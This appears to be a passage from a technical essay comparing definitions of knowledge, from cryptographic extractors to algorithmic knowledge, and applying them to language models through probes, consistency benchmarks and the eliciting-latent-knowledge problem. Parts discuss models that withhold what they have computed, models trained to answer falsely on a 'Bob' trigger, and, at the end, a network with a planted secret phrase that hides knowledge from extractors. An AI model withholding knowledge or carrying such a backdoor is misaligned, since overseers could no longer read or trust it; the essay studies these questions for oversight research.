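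Precise zero knowledge also protects facts that are only moderately hard to find. In one of Pass's examples, a researcher has taken n⁵ steps to find a correlation in a public database and wants to prove it without helping anyone discover a second correlation. Ordinary zero knowledge offers little here, because a simulator that runs in polynomial time could find the second one by itself. Precise zero knowledge guarantees that a verifier who finds it after the conversation could have found it about as fast without talking to the researcher. Since the definition doesn't mention polynomial time, it would still be meaningful if P were equal to NP.

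Precise simulators are hard to build. A *black-box* simulator may only feed messages to the verifier's program and read its replies. Pass proves that precise zero-knowledge proofs with such simulators exist only for trivial statements, those whose truth the verifier could efficiently determine alone. All classical and all practical protocols have black-box simulators. Before his work, no published zero-knowledge protocol without trusted setup had a precise simulator.

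His own constructions avoid this with a simulator that learns, in a very weak sense, how the verifier's running time varies, and then uses what it has learned. The simulator needs more than the verifier's replies, because it has to count the verifier's steps.

An extractor for Schnorr's protocol can limit its running time by counting the prover's steps. Suppose a prover answers every challenge correctly but takes a varying amount of time. The extractor lets him answer one random challenge and records the number of steps he took, t. Then it rewinds him, sends another random challenge and stops him if he takes more than t steps. The two runs are equally likely to be the longer one, so he finishes the second run within t steps with probability at least 1/2. If he does, the extractor has two answers, from which it can calculate the secret, and the two runs took at most 2t steps in total. If the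 protocol has twenty such rounds, the probability that the extractor fails in every round is below one in a million.

One objection to such tight limits, found in Aaronson's essay, is that small gaps, such as that between n and 2n steps, depend too much on technology and on how one models a computer, while the gap between polynomial and exponential time does not. Pass's definition does depend partly on the machine model, since he assumes that one program can run another with an overhead proportional to its running time. But it can be used to judge a single conversation.

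### A class of machines, one machine or one run

A polynomial limit is relative to a class of machines. It applies equally to slow and fast computers, and an agent can combine abilities that fall within the limit without exceeding it. These properties let Aaronson apply it to knowing how, and let Artemov and Kuznets use it to test a logic. However, it can't be used to decide what an agent knows about a single number.

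Duc and Soysal's limits are relative to one machine or person with a certain speed. They can be applied to a single number, but an agent can come to know more by buying a faster processor, and the limits fail when the agent combines several pieces of knowledge.

Pass's limit depends on how many steps the machine takes in a particular run. Suppose two machines hold the same 19-digit product of two primes, and each convinces a verifier, in a precise proof of knowledge, that it knows the factors. One machine has the factors in its memory and takes a thousand steps. The other finds them by trial division during the conversation and takes three billion. Both count as knowing the factors, but the first must be able to produce them in about two thousand steps, while the second may take six billion. A machine that holds only the product, and has no faster method than trial division, could not convince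 the verifier in a thousand steps except by luck.

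## Measuring what a neural network knows

Anyone who has a language model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, can copy the model, stop it and rewind it, as the extractor does with the prover in Schnorr's protocol. They can also look at every step of its computation. This makes language models convenient for applying definitions of knowledge. But to apply algorithmic knowledge, we have to decide which part of the model is the agent's algorithm and which is its data, and nothing in a neural network marks the boundary.

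### Where the algorithm ends

A language model reads a text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. This computation is called a *forward pass*, and the intermediate lists of numbers it produces at each layer of the network are called *activations*. To produce an answer, a small program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The program either always picks the most probable token (*greedy decoding*) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (*sampling*).

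The simplest way to fit this into an algorithmic system is to treat the prompt as the data. The algorithm consists of the weights, the rule for picking tokens and a limit on the length of the answer. The query φ is a question at the end of the prompt, and the model has algorithmic knowledge of φ if the algorithm outputs "Yes".

We could also count the weights as data and treat the algorithm as a general program that runs any network, just as a decryption key can be part of the data or part of the program. This does not change the answers, but it changes whether the algorithm is sound, because soundness covers every point where the agent uses the algorithm. One wrong "Yes" from a network with random weights would make the general program unsound for every other network too. So it makes more sense to put the weights in the algorithm.

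The rule for picking tokens affects what the model knows. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues asked Google's Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" a probability of 0.012. With greedy decoding, it answers "BMW", so it does not know the manufacturer. With sampling, it answers "Volvo" about once in 80 attempts.

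Some models write out a *reasoning trace* before they answer. The trace adds intermediate results to the model's own data, so the model can gain algorithmic knowledge as it writes, like a receiver who records one trial division in each round. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) describes a similar process, in which reasoning makes latent knowledge explicit, using a measure of information that depends on a computational budget.

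We can also include the activations in the data and attach a new algorithm that reads them, such as a probe. In the framework of Halpern, Moses and Vardi, this creates a different agent, because the algorithm is part of an agent's local state. Whether the network knows something is therefore a separate question from whether it knows it with a probe attached.

Soundness is too strict a requirement for facts about the world. Suppose we ask a model who a certain actor is married to. The weights stopped changing when training ended, so they are the same whether or not the actor has divorced since. The model therefore can't know, in the sense of K, who his current spouse is, and a sound algorithm can't answer "Yes" to any name. Most empirical facts have a similar problem, because the training text could have contained the same sentences even if they were false. We can only require reliability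 over some collection of questions.

### Definitions based on the model's own answers

One group of definitions measures knowledge only by the model's own outputs. These definitions differ mainly in how many phrasings of a question the model must answer correctly.

Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, require only one. They write a fact as a subject s, a relation r and an answer a, such as (France, capital, Paris). The fact is *known* if there is some context, not containing s, r or a, such that the model's next token is a when it reads

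context, s, r

If no context has this effect, the fact is *unknown*. In practice, a fact counts as known if at least one of several prompts with worked examples gets the right answer.

The context must not contain the answer, so a prompt can't give it away. But the condition requires only that a suitable context exists. The same problem arose with saying that an agent can compute whatever some program he can run would answer. Some other context may well make the model continue with "Lyon", and then (France, capital, Lyon) meets the same condition. Lucky guesses are also a problem. Gong and colleagues also sorted questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. A model that guessed at random would get a question right at least once in ten independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent.

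Their experiments show how much the prompt matters. They further trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on facts that it had not known according to this test. With the same weights, the model then answered 28 per cent of test questions correctly when they asked plainly, and 42 per cent when they put helpful text, such as worked examples, before each question.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) takes the opposite approach and measures agreement across contexts. It treats the model's parameters as a knowledge base of simple formulas and estimates the probability that this base implies a given answer. The formulas can't be read directly, so the estimate is based on how consistently the model gives the same answer in different contexts. The contexts take the place of possible worlds, so an answer that the model gives in all of them counts as implied. But unlike possible worlds, which differ in their facts,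 contexts differ only in how the question is asked. A model that repeated a popular misconception in every context would get the highest score, so the method measures something closer to firm belief than to knowledge.

Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, define a model's *explicit knowledge* as the questions and tasks it can solve with sufficiently high probability, within a fixed computation budget, by continuing a text. Requiring high probability rules out most lucky guesses. They note that explicit knowledge depends on the rule for picking tokens and is a poor measure for a model that has learned only to continue text, not to answer questions. Further training can also reduce it, since a model that learns to refuse certain questions loses explicit knowledge of answers it would have given before.

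*Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to ask the questions. It defines the *extractable knowledge frontier* of a model on a topic as the set of distinct, valid statements that a fixed questioning procedure could draw out of the model if the questioning continued forever. In practice, the procedure stops after 15 turns, or sooner if it finds little that is new. The most productive procedure splits a topic into a tree of subtopics and questions the model about each one, which yields more than repeatedly asking "What else?".

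Yang and colleagues state that the frontier depends on the procedure and is not an intrinsic property of the model. A cryptographic extractor, by contrast, must succeed with every prover that convinces the verifier. Nobody has such a guarantee for language models, so a questioning procedure can show that a model can state something, but its failure doesn't show that the model can't, because a better procedure might have succeeded.

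### Do the answers follow from one another?

An agent with possible-worlds knowledge gives the same answer to equivalent questions. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tests how far this holds for language models. Gu and Chen wrote 350 short logic questions and four variants of each. One variant might ask whether it is not the case that cats are not mammals, and another might replace "if it rains, the ground is wet" with "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Most variants have the same answer as the original, and some have the opposite one. A model passes only if it answers the original question and all four variants correctly.

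| Model, tested in April 2026 | Original question right | All five right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

If the variants had been as easy as the originals and the errors independent, GPT-5.4-mini would have passed about 95 per cent of the families. It got 98.7 per cent of the pairs right when Gu and Chen changed only the wording, by putting the sentence into the passive voice, but only 72.4 per cent when they reversed an implication by negating both sides.

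These failures seem to come from limits on computation. A reversed implication has the same topic as the original, so a logic that separates sentences by topic predicts no difference between them. But working out the reversed implication takes an extra step, and we would expect a model to do better the longer it spends on such steps.

High reasoning effort helped GPT-5.4-mini but did not raise GPT-5.4's overall score. GPT-5.4's score on nested negations rose from 50 to 94 per cent, while its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92 to 20 per cent. It wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some". In Duc's logic, an agent who can answer within x units of time can also answer within any longer time. The same model at two reasoning settings need not obey this principle.

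"Cannot be determined" also differs from the "?" in algorithmic knowledge, which is never wrong. "Cannot be determined" means that the premises leave the question open, and here that was false. The prompt allowed only "Yes", "No" and "Cannot be determined", so it had no option for a model that was unsure.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, compared the inferences models make in a long task with those they accept when asked directly. They had each model write proofs for 300 problems in propositional logic, in a notation where every step names the lines it follows from. They then gave the model each of its steps separately and asked whether the conclusion followed. Models often rejected inferences they had used in their own proofs.

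To summarise this, they take the share x of a model's proofs that contain at least one step the model rejects, and compute an *epistemic stability index*:

1 − log(1 + 5x) / log 6

The index is 1 if the model never contradicts itself and 0 if every proof contains a rejected step. Among nine leading models, GPT-5.2 scored highest with 0.62, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest with 0.27. The logarithm in the index exaggerates small amounts of inconsistency, so these values are not probabilities that a proof agrees with the model's own judgements, although Arkoudas and Batzoglou read them that way. Solving for x shows that about 20 per cent of GPT-5.2's proofs contained a rejected step, compared with about 54 per cent for the two lowest-scoring models.

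Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that models can often judge a single proof step but fail to use that ability when they write a whole proof. In an algorithmic system, the weights are the same in both cases and only the data differ. A larger program that wrote a proof, asked the model about each step and repaired the steps it rejected would therefore know more than the model that writes the proof in one go. They also point out that a model with a high index gains less from checking itself, because it would accept its own mistakes.

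No possible world fits contradictory data, so an agent who receives them knows every sentence in the sense of K. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave models contradictory statements about the positions of fictional places and asked them either to work out how two places were related or to point out the contradiction. GPT-4o pointed out the contradiction in 15 per cent of 380 cases, while the reasoning model o4-mini did so in 99 per cent.

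Similar tests can use the probabilities that a model assigns to words instead of its finished answers. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) describes a set of these tests based on facts about categories. The model should accept either a statement or its negation, but not both. If it accepts that a golden retriever is a dog and that a dog is an animal, it should also accept that a golden retriever is an animal.

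A model may also have trouble assembling facts that it learned separately. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to about three billion parameters on invented diary entries, then asked them to recall everything a particular person had written, which requires knowing when the list is complete. Smaller models tended to recall a random number of entries, and larger ones often got the number right when they had enough training data. All the models did much better if each person's entries had been in a single training document. The Flan-T5 models were almost perfect in that case but did poorly when the entries had been in separate documents.

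### Reading the answer from inside

A model's answers may also leave out something it has worked out. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described this problem in a 2021 report on *eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the *predictor*, takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the cameras will show next. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so that the footage looked normal. To predict that footage, a good predictor might have had to work out what the thief was doing.

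Christiano and colleagues mostly picture the predictor as having an internal model of the world, with variables for things like the position of the diamond, and making its predictions by calculating the likely values of these variables. They do not start from a formal definition of knowledge. In their picture, the predictor knows that the diamond is gone if its internal model implies this, whether or not its output shows it. Knowledge in this sense is part of a calculation that the machine performs, while an extractor establishes only what one could compute with the machine's help.

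To extract this knowledge, people would train a *reporter*, a second network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?". They can train it only on questions whose answers they know. A *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor has inferred, would do well in training, but so would a *human simulator*, which reports what a person looking at the footage would believe. The two agree whenever people judge correctly. They disagree when the thief has fooled people, and then only the direct translator is useful. Christiano and colleagues considered ways to favour the direct translator, such as penalising reporters that are complicated or slow, but for each they could describe a hypothetical case in which training would still produce the human simulator.

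Cryptographers can check an extractor's output against a witness relation. No such relation exists for the position of the diamond, so nobody can tell from the reporter's answer which kind of reporter gave it.

### Hidden knowledge in three models

Gekhman and colleagues studied an easier version of the problem, with questions whose answers are on record. They define how well a model knows the answer to a question relative to a *scoring function*, which takes the question and a candidate answer and uses the model to produce a number. The degree of knowledge is

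(pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

*External* scoring functions may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while *internal* ones may also use its activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal function outperforms every external one, on average over a set of facts, by more than chance would explain.

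They compared three external functions with a probe. The external functions were the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model judges the answer correct when someone proposes it. For the Volvo B58, the candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs:

| Candidate | Probability of the answer | Adjusted for length | Judged correct | Probe |
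|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

In the full study, Gekhman and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and drew 1,000 answers to each question from each model. Another model compared every answer with the recorded one, and the researchers checked 1,080 of its judgments by hand. If the recorded answer was not among the 1,000, they added it to the candidates.

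The probe ranked answers better than all three external functions for every model and every type of question. On average it scored 40 per cent higher than the best external function, ranging from 14 per cent higher for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. The best external function was always the model's own judgement of a proposed answer, so these models were better at recognising a right answer than at producing one.

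For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe scored the recorded answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2 per cent under a stricter test that also required the model to give the recorded answer a probability below 0.01. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because the counts in Gekhman and colleagues' paper imply roughly 200 distinct candidates for each spouse question, and a random ordering of 200 candidates would put the right one first only once in 200 attempts.

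Ranking answers correctly is not enough for algorithmic knowledge, however. For the Volvo, the probe gave every candidate a probability below one half, so a program that answered "Yes" above one half would reject all six. A cut-off at 0.07 would work here, but for another question the right answer might score 0.03 and the wrong ones 0.01. A probe could therefore rank the answers to every question perfectly even if no single cut-off would make it a reliable knowledge algorithm. One can still choose the top-scoring candidate. Doing this with the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2 per cent with greedy decoding to 23.7 per cent. Adding the recorded answers to the candidates raised it to 32.0 per cent, but only someone who already has those answers can do that.

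The comparison also favours the probe because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions, while the external functions had no training. Part of the gap may come from the training rather than from access to the activations. It would be fairer to compare the probe with a function of token probabilities trained on the same questions.

The definition has a related problem, because it compares an internal function with *every* external function, including one that contains a list of the right answers. No internal function can beat that one. Gekhman and colleagues exclude scoring functions fitted to the facts in question, but this only restricts how people find a function, and the function with the list still exists. Constant algorithms are a problem here too, and the study in effect compares functions that a researcher could find without using the answers.

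### What can be computed from the probabilities

Hongler and colleagues also define a model's *implicit knowledge* as the questions and tasks that an algorithm can solve within a fixed computation budget, using the probabilities that the model assigns to any text. This includes explicit knowledge, since generating an answer is one way of using the probabilities. The definition is much narrower than that of implicit knowledge in epistemic logic, which has no budget.

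The probability of a sentence is the simplest example of the difference. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/10. An algorithm with access to these probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of the sentence. Asking the model for that number usually doesn't produce the right answer, and someone who could only sample from the model would need about 10²⁰ attempts to see the sentence once.

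Algorithms can also use the probabilities to get at what a model takes to be true. For a statement s, one can compute

log P(s | "The following statement is true:") − log P(s | "The following statement is false:")

and classify s as true if the difference is positive. Hongler and colleagues suggest averaging over several phrasings, so that the result depends less on the prompt. In the terms of Gekhman and colleagues, this is an external scoring function. Implicit knowledge therefore lies between what a model says and what a probe can find in its activations.

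A fixed budget does not ensure that the knowledge comes from the model. An algorithm with time for 24 divisions can find the factor 83 of 8051 without the model, just as an extractor can solve an easy problem on its own, and the factor then counts as every model's implicit knowledge.

### When the probe does the work

The same thing can happen with a probe. If an untrained network merely copies its input and is given the number 8051, a probe powerful enough to carry out trial division can compute the factor 83 from the activations, even though the network hasn't found it. A *linear* probe, which only compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, couldn't do this. It could detect whether the number is odd, if some activation records the last binary digit.

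In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe itself contributes to its accuracy. They studied probes that predict grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. For each task they created a *control task*, in which every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them itself. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

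They found that popular probes for ELMo, a language model from 2018, were not selective, because they could also learn random labels well. Considering selectivity can also change the conclusion about where information sits in the network. Probes on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second layer, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

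Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected in 2020 that to measure how much information the activations contain, one should use the best probe available, since a weak one underestimates it. This is correct in standard information theory. But the activations are computed from the input, so they can't contain more information about a question than the input does. In this sense, the activations of the copying network contain the factors of any number it reads, and K gives the same result.

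A 2020 theory of *usable information* by Yilun Xu and colleagues avoids this by fixing a class V of permitted readers. Let H_V(Y) be the smallest average error, in bits, with which a reader in V can predict Y without seeing anything, and H_V(Y | X) the smallest average error if it sees X. The information about Y that V can use in X is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose Y is the result of a fair coin toss and X is an encrypted message containing it. If V includes every possible reader, X contains one bit of usable information about Y. If V includes only polynomial-time readers without the key, X contains almost none. Once someone decrypts the message, the same readers can use the whole bit. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can't create information in the standard sense. This is a natural way to describe what a network's layers do. If a network carried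 out trial division, a linear probe would recover more about the factors from its later layers than from its earlier ones.

The choice of V still matters, and no value is right for all purposes, but we can compare what the same readers achieve with and without the network. Hewitt and colleagues did this in 2021 by measuring what a probe can learn from the activations and subtracting what it can learn from a baseline, such as the raw input. Suppose a probe predicts a balanced yes-or-no fact with 90 per cent accuracy from the activations and 70 per cent from the input alone, and states its confidence correctly. It uses 0.53 bits from the activations and 0.12 from the input, so the network's processing accounts for about 0.41 bits.

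To keep the probe from memorising the test answers, Gekhman and colleagues also made it linear and removed training questions that overlapped with the test questions. A linear probe for Llama-3-8B has 4,096 weights and only about 4,000 labelled answers to learn from, so it could probably fit those answers even if the labels were random. The evidence therefore comes from its results on new questions.

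To train the probe, they used questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, and obtained a wrong answer to each by sampling more randomly. This was meant to avoid two problems. If the wrong answers in the training data are ones to which the model assigns low probability, the probe may learn to detect likelihood instead of truth. If the right answers come mostly from questions whose answers the model knows, and the wrong ones from questions whose answers it doesn't, the probe may learn to detect whether the model knows the answer. They did not test whether other training data would have caused these problems.

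Another approach is to train a probe without labels, so that it can't learn human opinions from them. Collin Burns and colleagues searched a model's activations for a feature that behaves like truth, in that it assigns a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. But Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that many features other than truth meet this condition. One such feature could be whether a character mentioned in the prompt believes the statement, which resembles the human simulator.

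Alex Mallen and colleagues tested probes on models they had trained to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained the probes on prompts where the models answered truthfully and applied them to prompts where the models did not. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the difference in performance between the two settings, and 75 per cent when the test questions were harder than the training questions. This is encouraging for reporters, although the researchers had trained the models to give the false answers and knew that the original models could answer correctly.

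None of these methods shows that the model uses what the probe finds. To test this, Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a model's activations and measured whether its predictions got worse. They found that how easily a probe could read a property did not indicate how much the model relied on it. For the Volvo B58, one could remove the feature the probe reads and see whether Gemma becomes worse at judging the proposed answer "Volvo Buses".

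## The definitions compared on six test cases

The definitions differ on whether a network knows a fact that a probe reads from its activations but the network never states. Six invented networks help show why.

All six networks have read the same number N, a product of two primes, and the question is what each knows about the smaller prime factor. For readability, N is 8051 and the factor is 83, but N stands for a 2,048-bit product of two equally long primes, which nobody can feasibly factor. Each network has eight billion weights and does roughly one multiplication per weight for every token, so a one-token answer takes about eight billion steps.

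### Four definitions and six verdicts

K applies to a network without changes. Under K, a network knows whatever is true at every point where it has the same weights and the same input. For X, the algorithm consists of the weights, a rule for picking tokens and a limit of 200 tokens per answer. The test sentence is "the smaller prime factor of N ends in 3".

The extractor definitions apply only to a machine that convinces a verifier. Most of these networks would not convince one, so the definitions as written would leave their cases undecided. We can decide them by dropping the verifier and keeping the extractor. A network then knows the factor if a single procedure, fixed in advance for all such networks and numbers, outputs the factor when given N and access to the network. The standard extractor may take polynomial time, and the precise one may take about twice as many steps as the network.

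Bellare and Goldreich give an extractor only the machine's messages. Pass gives it the machine's whole *view*, which consists of its input, private data, coin tosses and the messages it received. An extractor with the view and the network's program can recompute everything the network did. Anyone with a network's weights can do the same, so both extractors may read activations here.

| Network | K | X | Standard extractor | Precise extractor |
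|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the factor encrypted, without the key | Yes | No | No | No |
| Answers "Yes" to everything | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Only a very large probe can read the factor | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Answers only after a long reasoning trace | Yes | Only if the length limit allows the trace | Yes | Yes, in a run with the trace |
| Answers one wording but not its equivalent | Yes | For one wording | Yes | Yes, if the extractor uses the right wording |
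| Answers wrongly, but small probes read the factor | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Under K every network knows the factor, because N determines it.

The network with the encrypted factor is like the agent without the key in Halpern, Moses and Vardi's example. It can't answer, so it has no algorithmic knowledge. The extractors also have the ciphertext but no key, so they fail if the cipher is secure and factoring is hard. An extractor with the right key built in would work on this network but not on others. Pass also sketches a precise version of secure encryption, in which anything that can be computed in t steps from an encrypted message can be computed in about 2t steps from the message's length alone. Any secure cipher whose output looks random has this property, so with such a cipher the stored copy gives the network no significant advantage in computing the factor.

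The network that answers "Yes" to everything has algorithmic knowledge that the factor ends in 3, unless we require the algorithm to be sound. The extractors extract nothing from it, because it gives the same answers for every number.

In the third network, the activations contain the factor in a scrambled form, and only a probe with 100 billion weights has learned to unscramble it. Running this probe takes fewer than 2,048⁴ steps, so a polynomial limit with an exponent of 4 allows it, provided that probe size grows no faster than this for longer numbers. The precise extractor is limited to about 16 billion steps, which is too few to run the probe. If the probe had instead memorised the factors of the numbers in its training data, both extractors would fail on new numbers.

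The fourth network stores the encrypted factor and the key, but it has to write out the decryption, which takes 10,000 tokens. It has algorithmic knowledge of the factor with a limit of 20,000 tokens but not with a limit of 200. The standard extractor lets it finish the decryption. The precise definition takes the length of the trace into account. A run with the trace takes 80 trillion steps, so we can say that the network knows the factor given that many steps, but not that it knows the factor in a run where it answers at once.

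The fifth network gives the right answer about "the smaller prime factor of N" but answers "I don't know" about "the smaller of the two primes whose product is N". Halpern, Moses and Vardi accept that an agent's algorithm may respond to the form of a sentence, so X gives different results for the two wordings. An extractor uses the wording that works to get the factor, 83, which answers both questions. The precise extractor has time for at most two attempts, so it can't try fifty wordings.

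The last network answers that the factor ends in 7. But 1,024 linear probes, one for each binary digit of the factor, recover the correct factor from its activations. With 4,096 activations, the probes need about four million multiplications, a two-thousandth of the number the network performs for one token. Both extractors therefore succeed. Under X, the network doesn't know that the factor ends in 3, which is true, and "knows" that it ends in 7, which is false.

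### Why a string is harder to fake than a "Yes"

X and the extractors differ on the last network because X uses the program the network itself runs, while an extractor is a program somebody else runs on the network. For the extractor, it doesn't matter that the network's own program gives a wrong answer. They differ on the network that always answers "Yes" because X doesn't check whether the answers are true. Adding a check to X means comparing the answers with K, which requires a model of all the possible situations, whereas anyone can check an extracted factor with one division.

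The definition requires only that an extractor exists, not that it is fixed in the agent's state. For a single yes-or-no fact, this requirement is trivial, because one of two constant programs always gives the right answer. It is also trivial for any thousand yes-or-no questions chosen in advance, because some short program prints the correct list of answers, and for a fixed string such as 83, because some program prints that string.

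The extractor definition isn't empty, because one procedure has to work for all the numbers. If an extractor had a built-in list of a billion 1,024-bit primes, the probability that a randomly chosen N has a factor on the list would be below 1 in 2⁹⁸⁰, since there are about 2¹⁰¹³ such primes. Requiring a string as output, rather than a single bit, has two further advantages. A guessed factor is almost never right, whereas a guessed bit is right half the time. The extractor can also check its result and report failure instead of giving a wrong answer.

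Bellare and Goldreich say that giving each prover its own extractor would make little sense in practice, because their provers may have private input built in. They would allow it for provers that are ordinary programs without such input. A trained network has billions of built-in numbers, so it belongs with the provers for which they want a single extractor. Pass's definition allows a different extractor for each program, but each extractor has to work for all private inputs. If we treat the weights as the private input of a general program that runs any network, one extractor should therefore work for all networks. Pass uses this method to get a universal version of his simulators, and it seems to work for extractors too.

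A limit on steps doesn't rule out an extractor that solves an easy problem without the network, as it could if N really is 8051. Eight billion steps are enough to try every possible divisor of a 19-digit number. The precise definition allows many steps for a large network, so the network counts as knowing many things that it never computes. Complexity theorists meet a similar difficulty when they define the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. They call a problem hardest if a program given answers to it could solve all the others. But if that program may take polynomial time, it can ignore the answers and solve the other problems directly, so every problem counts as hardest. They therefore allow only weaker programs, such as those with very little memory. For a network, one can restrict the extractor in the same way or measure how well it does without the network.

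### Probes that work on unseen questions

A probe that generalises to unseen questions has part of an extractor's protection. Researchers fix the probe before they draw the test questions, so storing the answers to the training questions doesn't help. Suppose a probe gets 70 per cent of 1,000 balanced yes-or-no questions right. A constant answer would get about 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so luck can't explain the result. But the questions must be independent, and the probe must do better than one that sees only the questions.

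A probe trained on one network is usually useless on another, where the same activation means something else, so the probe isn't universal. Researchers can apply the method of training a probe to any network, but the method needs labelled answers to other questions, which a cryptographic extractor doesn't have.

A probe also comes with a weaker guarantee than an extractor. A proof that an extractor works covers every statement, including those chosen by someone who wants it to fail. If a probe makes no errors on 1,000 test questions, we can be 95 per cent confident that it errs on fewer than about 0.3 per cent of questions drawn in the same way. This bound does not apply to other kinds of questions, such as those a human simulator would get wrong.

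The digit probes on the last network do much better, because anyone can check their answer by division, even for a number whose factors nobody has published. However, the probes must be very accurate. If each is right 99 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all 1,024 digits are right only about once in 30,000 attempts. At 99.9 per cent, they are all right 36 per cent of the time.

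A single probe that reads only whether the factor ends in 3 has no such check. It might be just as accurate, but we could test this only on numbers whose factors we already had.

### The case for algorithmic knowledge

Algorithmic knowledge applies to any sentence the agent's program can take as input. A network can have algorithmic knowledge that a door is locked, that a poem is sad or that an instruction conflicts with an earlier one. None of these sentences has a witness that a program could check.

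X also applies to mistakes. A wrong "Yes" describes a belief, which the agent may later revise. An extractor can't find a witness for a falsehood, so it can't describe a network that consistently treats the factor as ending in 7 when it doesn't. With X, comparing the network's own algorithm with a probe can also separate two kinds of wrong answer. If both give 7, the network is probably mistaken, but if the network gives 7 and the probe gives 3, the network may be withholding what it has worked out.

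Sentences can also be about other agents' knowledge, as in "Alice knows that Eve does not know the key". Extractors have trouble with such sentences, and Bellare and Goldreich's result about records of conversations shows why. If a proof of knowledge is zero-knowledge, a single accepted conversation can't be enough to extract the secret, so Alice's recording of Bob's successful login is not a witness for what she knows about him.

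The main objection is that X covers only what the chosen algorithm answers, so the last network doesn't count as knowing a factor that four million multiplications would reveal. A defender can reply that the modeller may choose another algorithm to suit the application. We should use the network's own answers to find out what answers a user would get, and include the probe to find out what an engineer could read from the network.

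This reply is right, but the modeller then needs the restrictions that cryptographers put on extractors. Without them, he could add the probe with 100 billion weights, or one that contains the answer, and any network would have algorithmic knowledge of the factor.

### The case for extractors

Extractors find knowledge that a machine has but doesn't state. In Bellare and Goldreich's explanation, a prover knows a witness if it can be modified to output one. This fits networks well because people often modify them, by rewording a prompt, allowing a longer trace or attaching a probe. The network that fails under one wording and the one that gives a wrong answer both count as knowing the factor, which is what we want if we are worried about what they could be made to reveal.

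The definition also yields numbers. Bellare and Goldreich prove that theirs is equivalent to one in which the extractor takes polynomial time on average and outputs either a witness or a symbol for failure. If p is the probability that the prover convinces the verifier and κ is the knowledge error, the extractor must succeed with probability at least

p − κ

When the knowledge error κ is zero, the proof that the two kinds of extractor are equivalent is short. One kind needs time proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability that the prover convinces the verifier. If we run it only when the prover succeeds in a trial conversation, it runs with probability p, so its average time is polynomial, though it may now fail. In the other direction, we repeat the extractor that may fail until it succeeds. If a prover convinces the verifier 30 per cent of the time and κ is 10 per cent, the extractor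 that may fail gets the secret in at least one attempt in five.

Unlike Bellare and Goldreich, Karthikeyan and colleagues assume that provers run in polynomial time, as any network does if the length of its answers is limited.

The most serious objection is that most of what a language model might know has no checkable witness. Defenders can point out that more questions are checkable than it seems. A program can check a formal proof, a password, a solution to a scheduling problem or code that must pass given tests. For questions about recorded facts, the record can serve as the check during testing. But nobody has such a record for the diamond in the vault, and people would most like an extractor for questions of that kind.

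Extraction can also fail on a machine that knows the factor. Suppose a network stores the factor encrypted under a random 128-bit phrase and decrypts it whenever the phrase appears in the prompt. Whoever planted the phrase can get the factor at any time. Without the phrase, an extractor would need around 2¹²⁷ attempts, and reading the weights wouldn't help if the cipher is secure.

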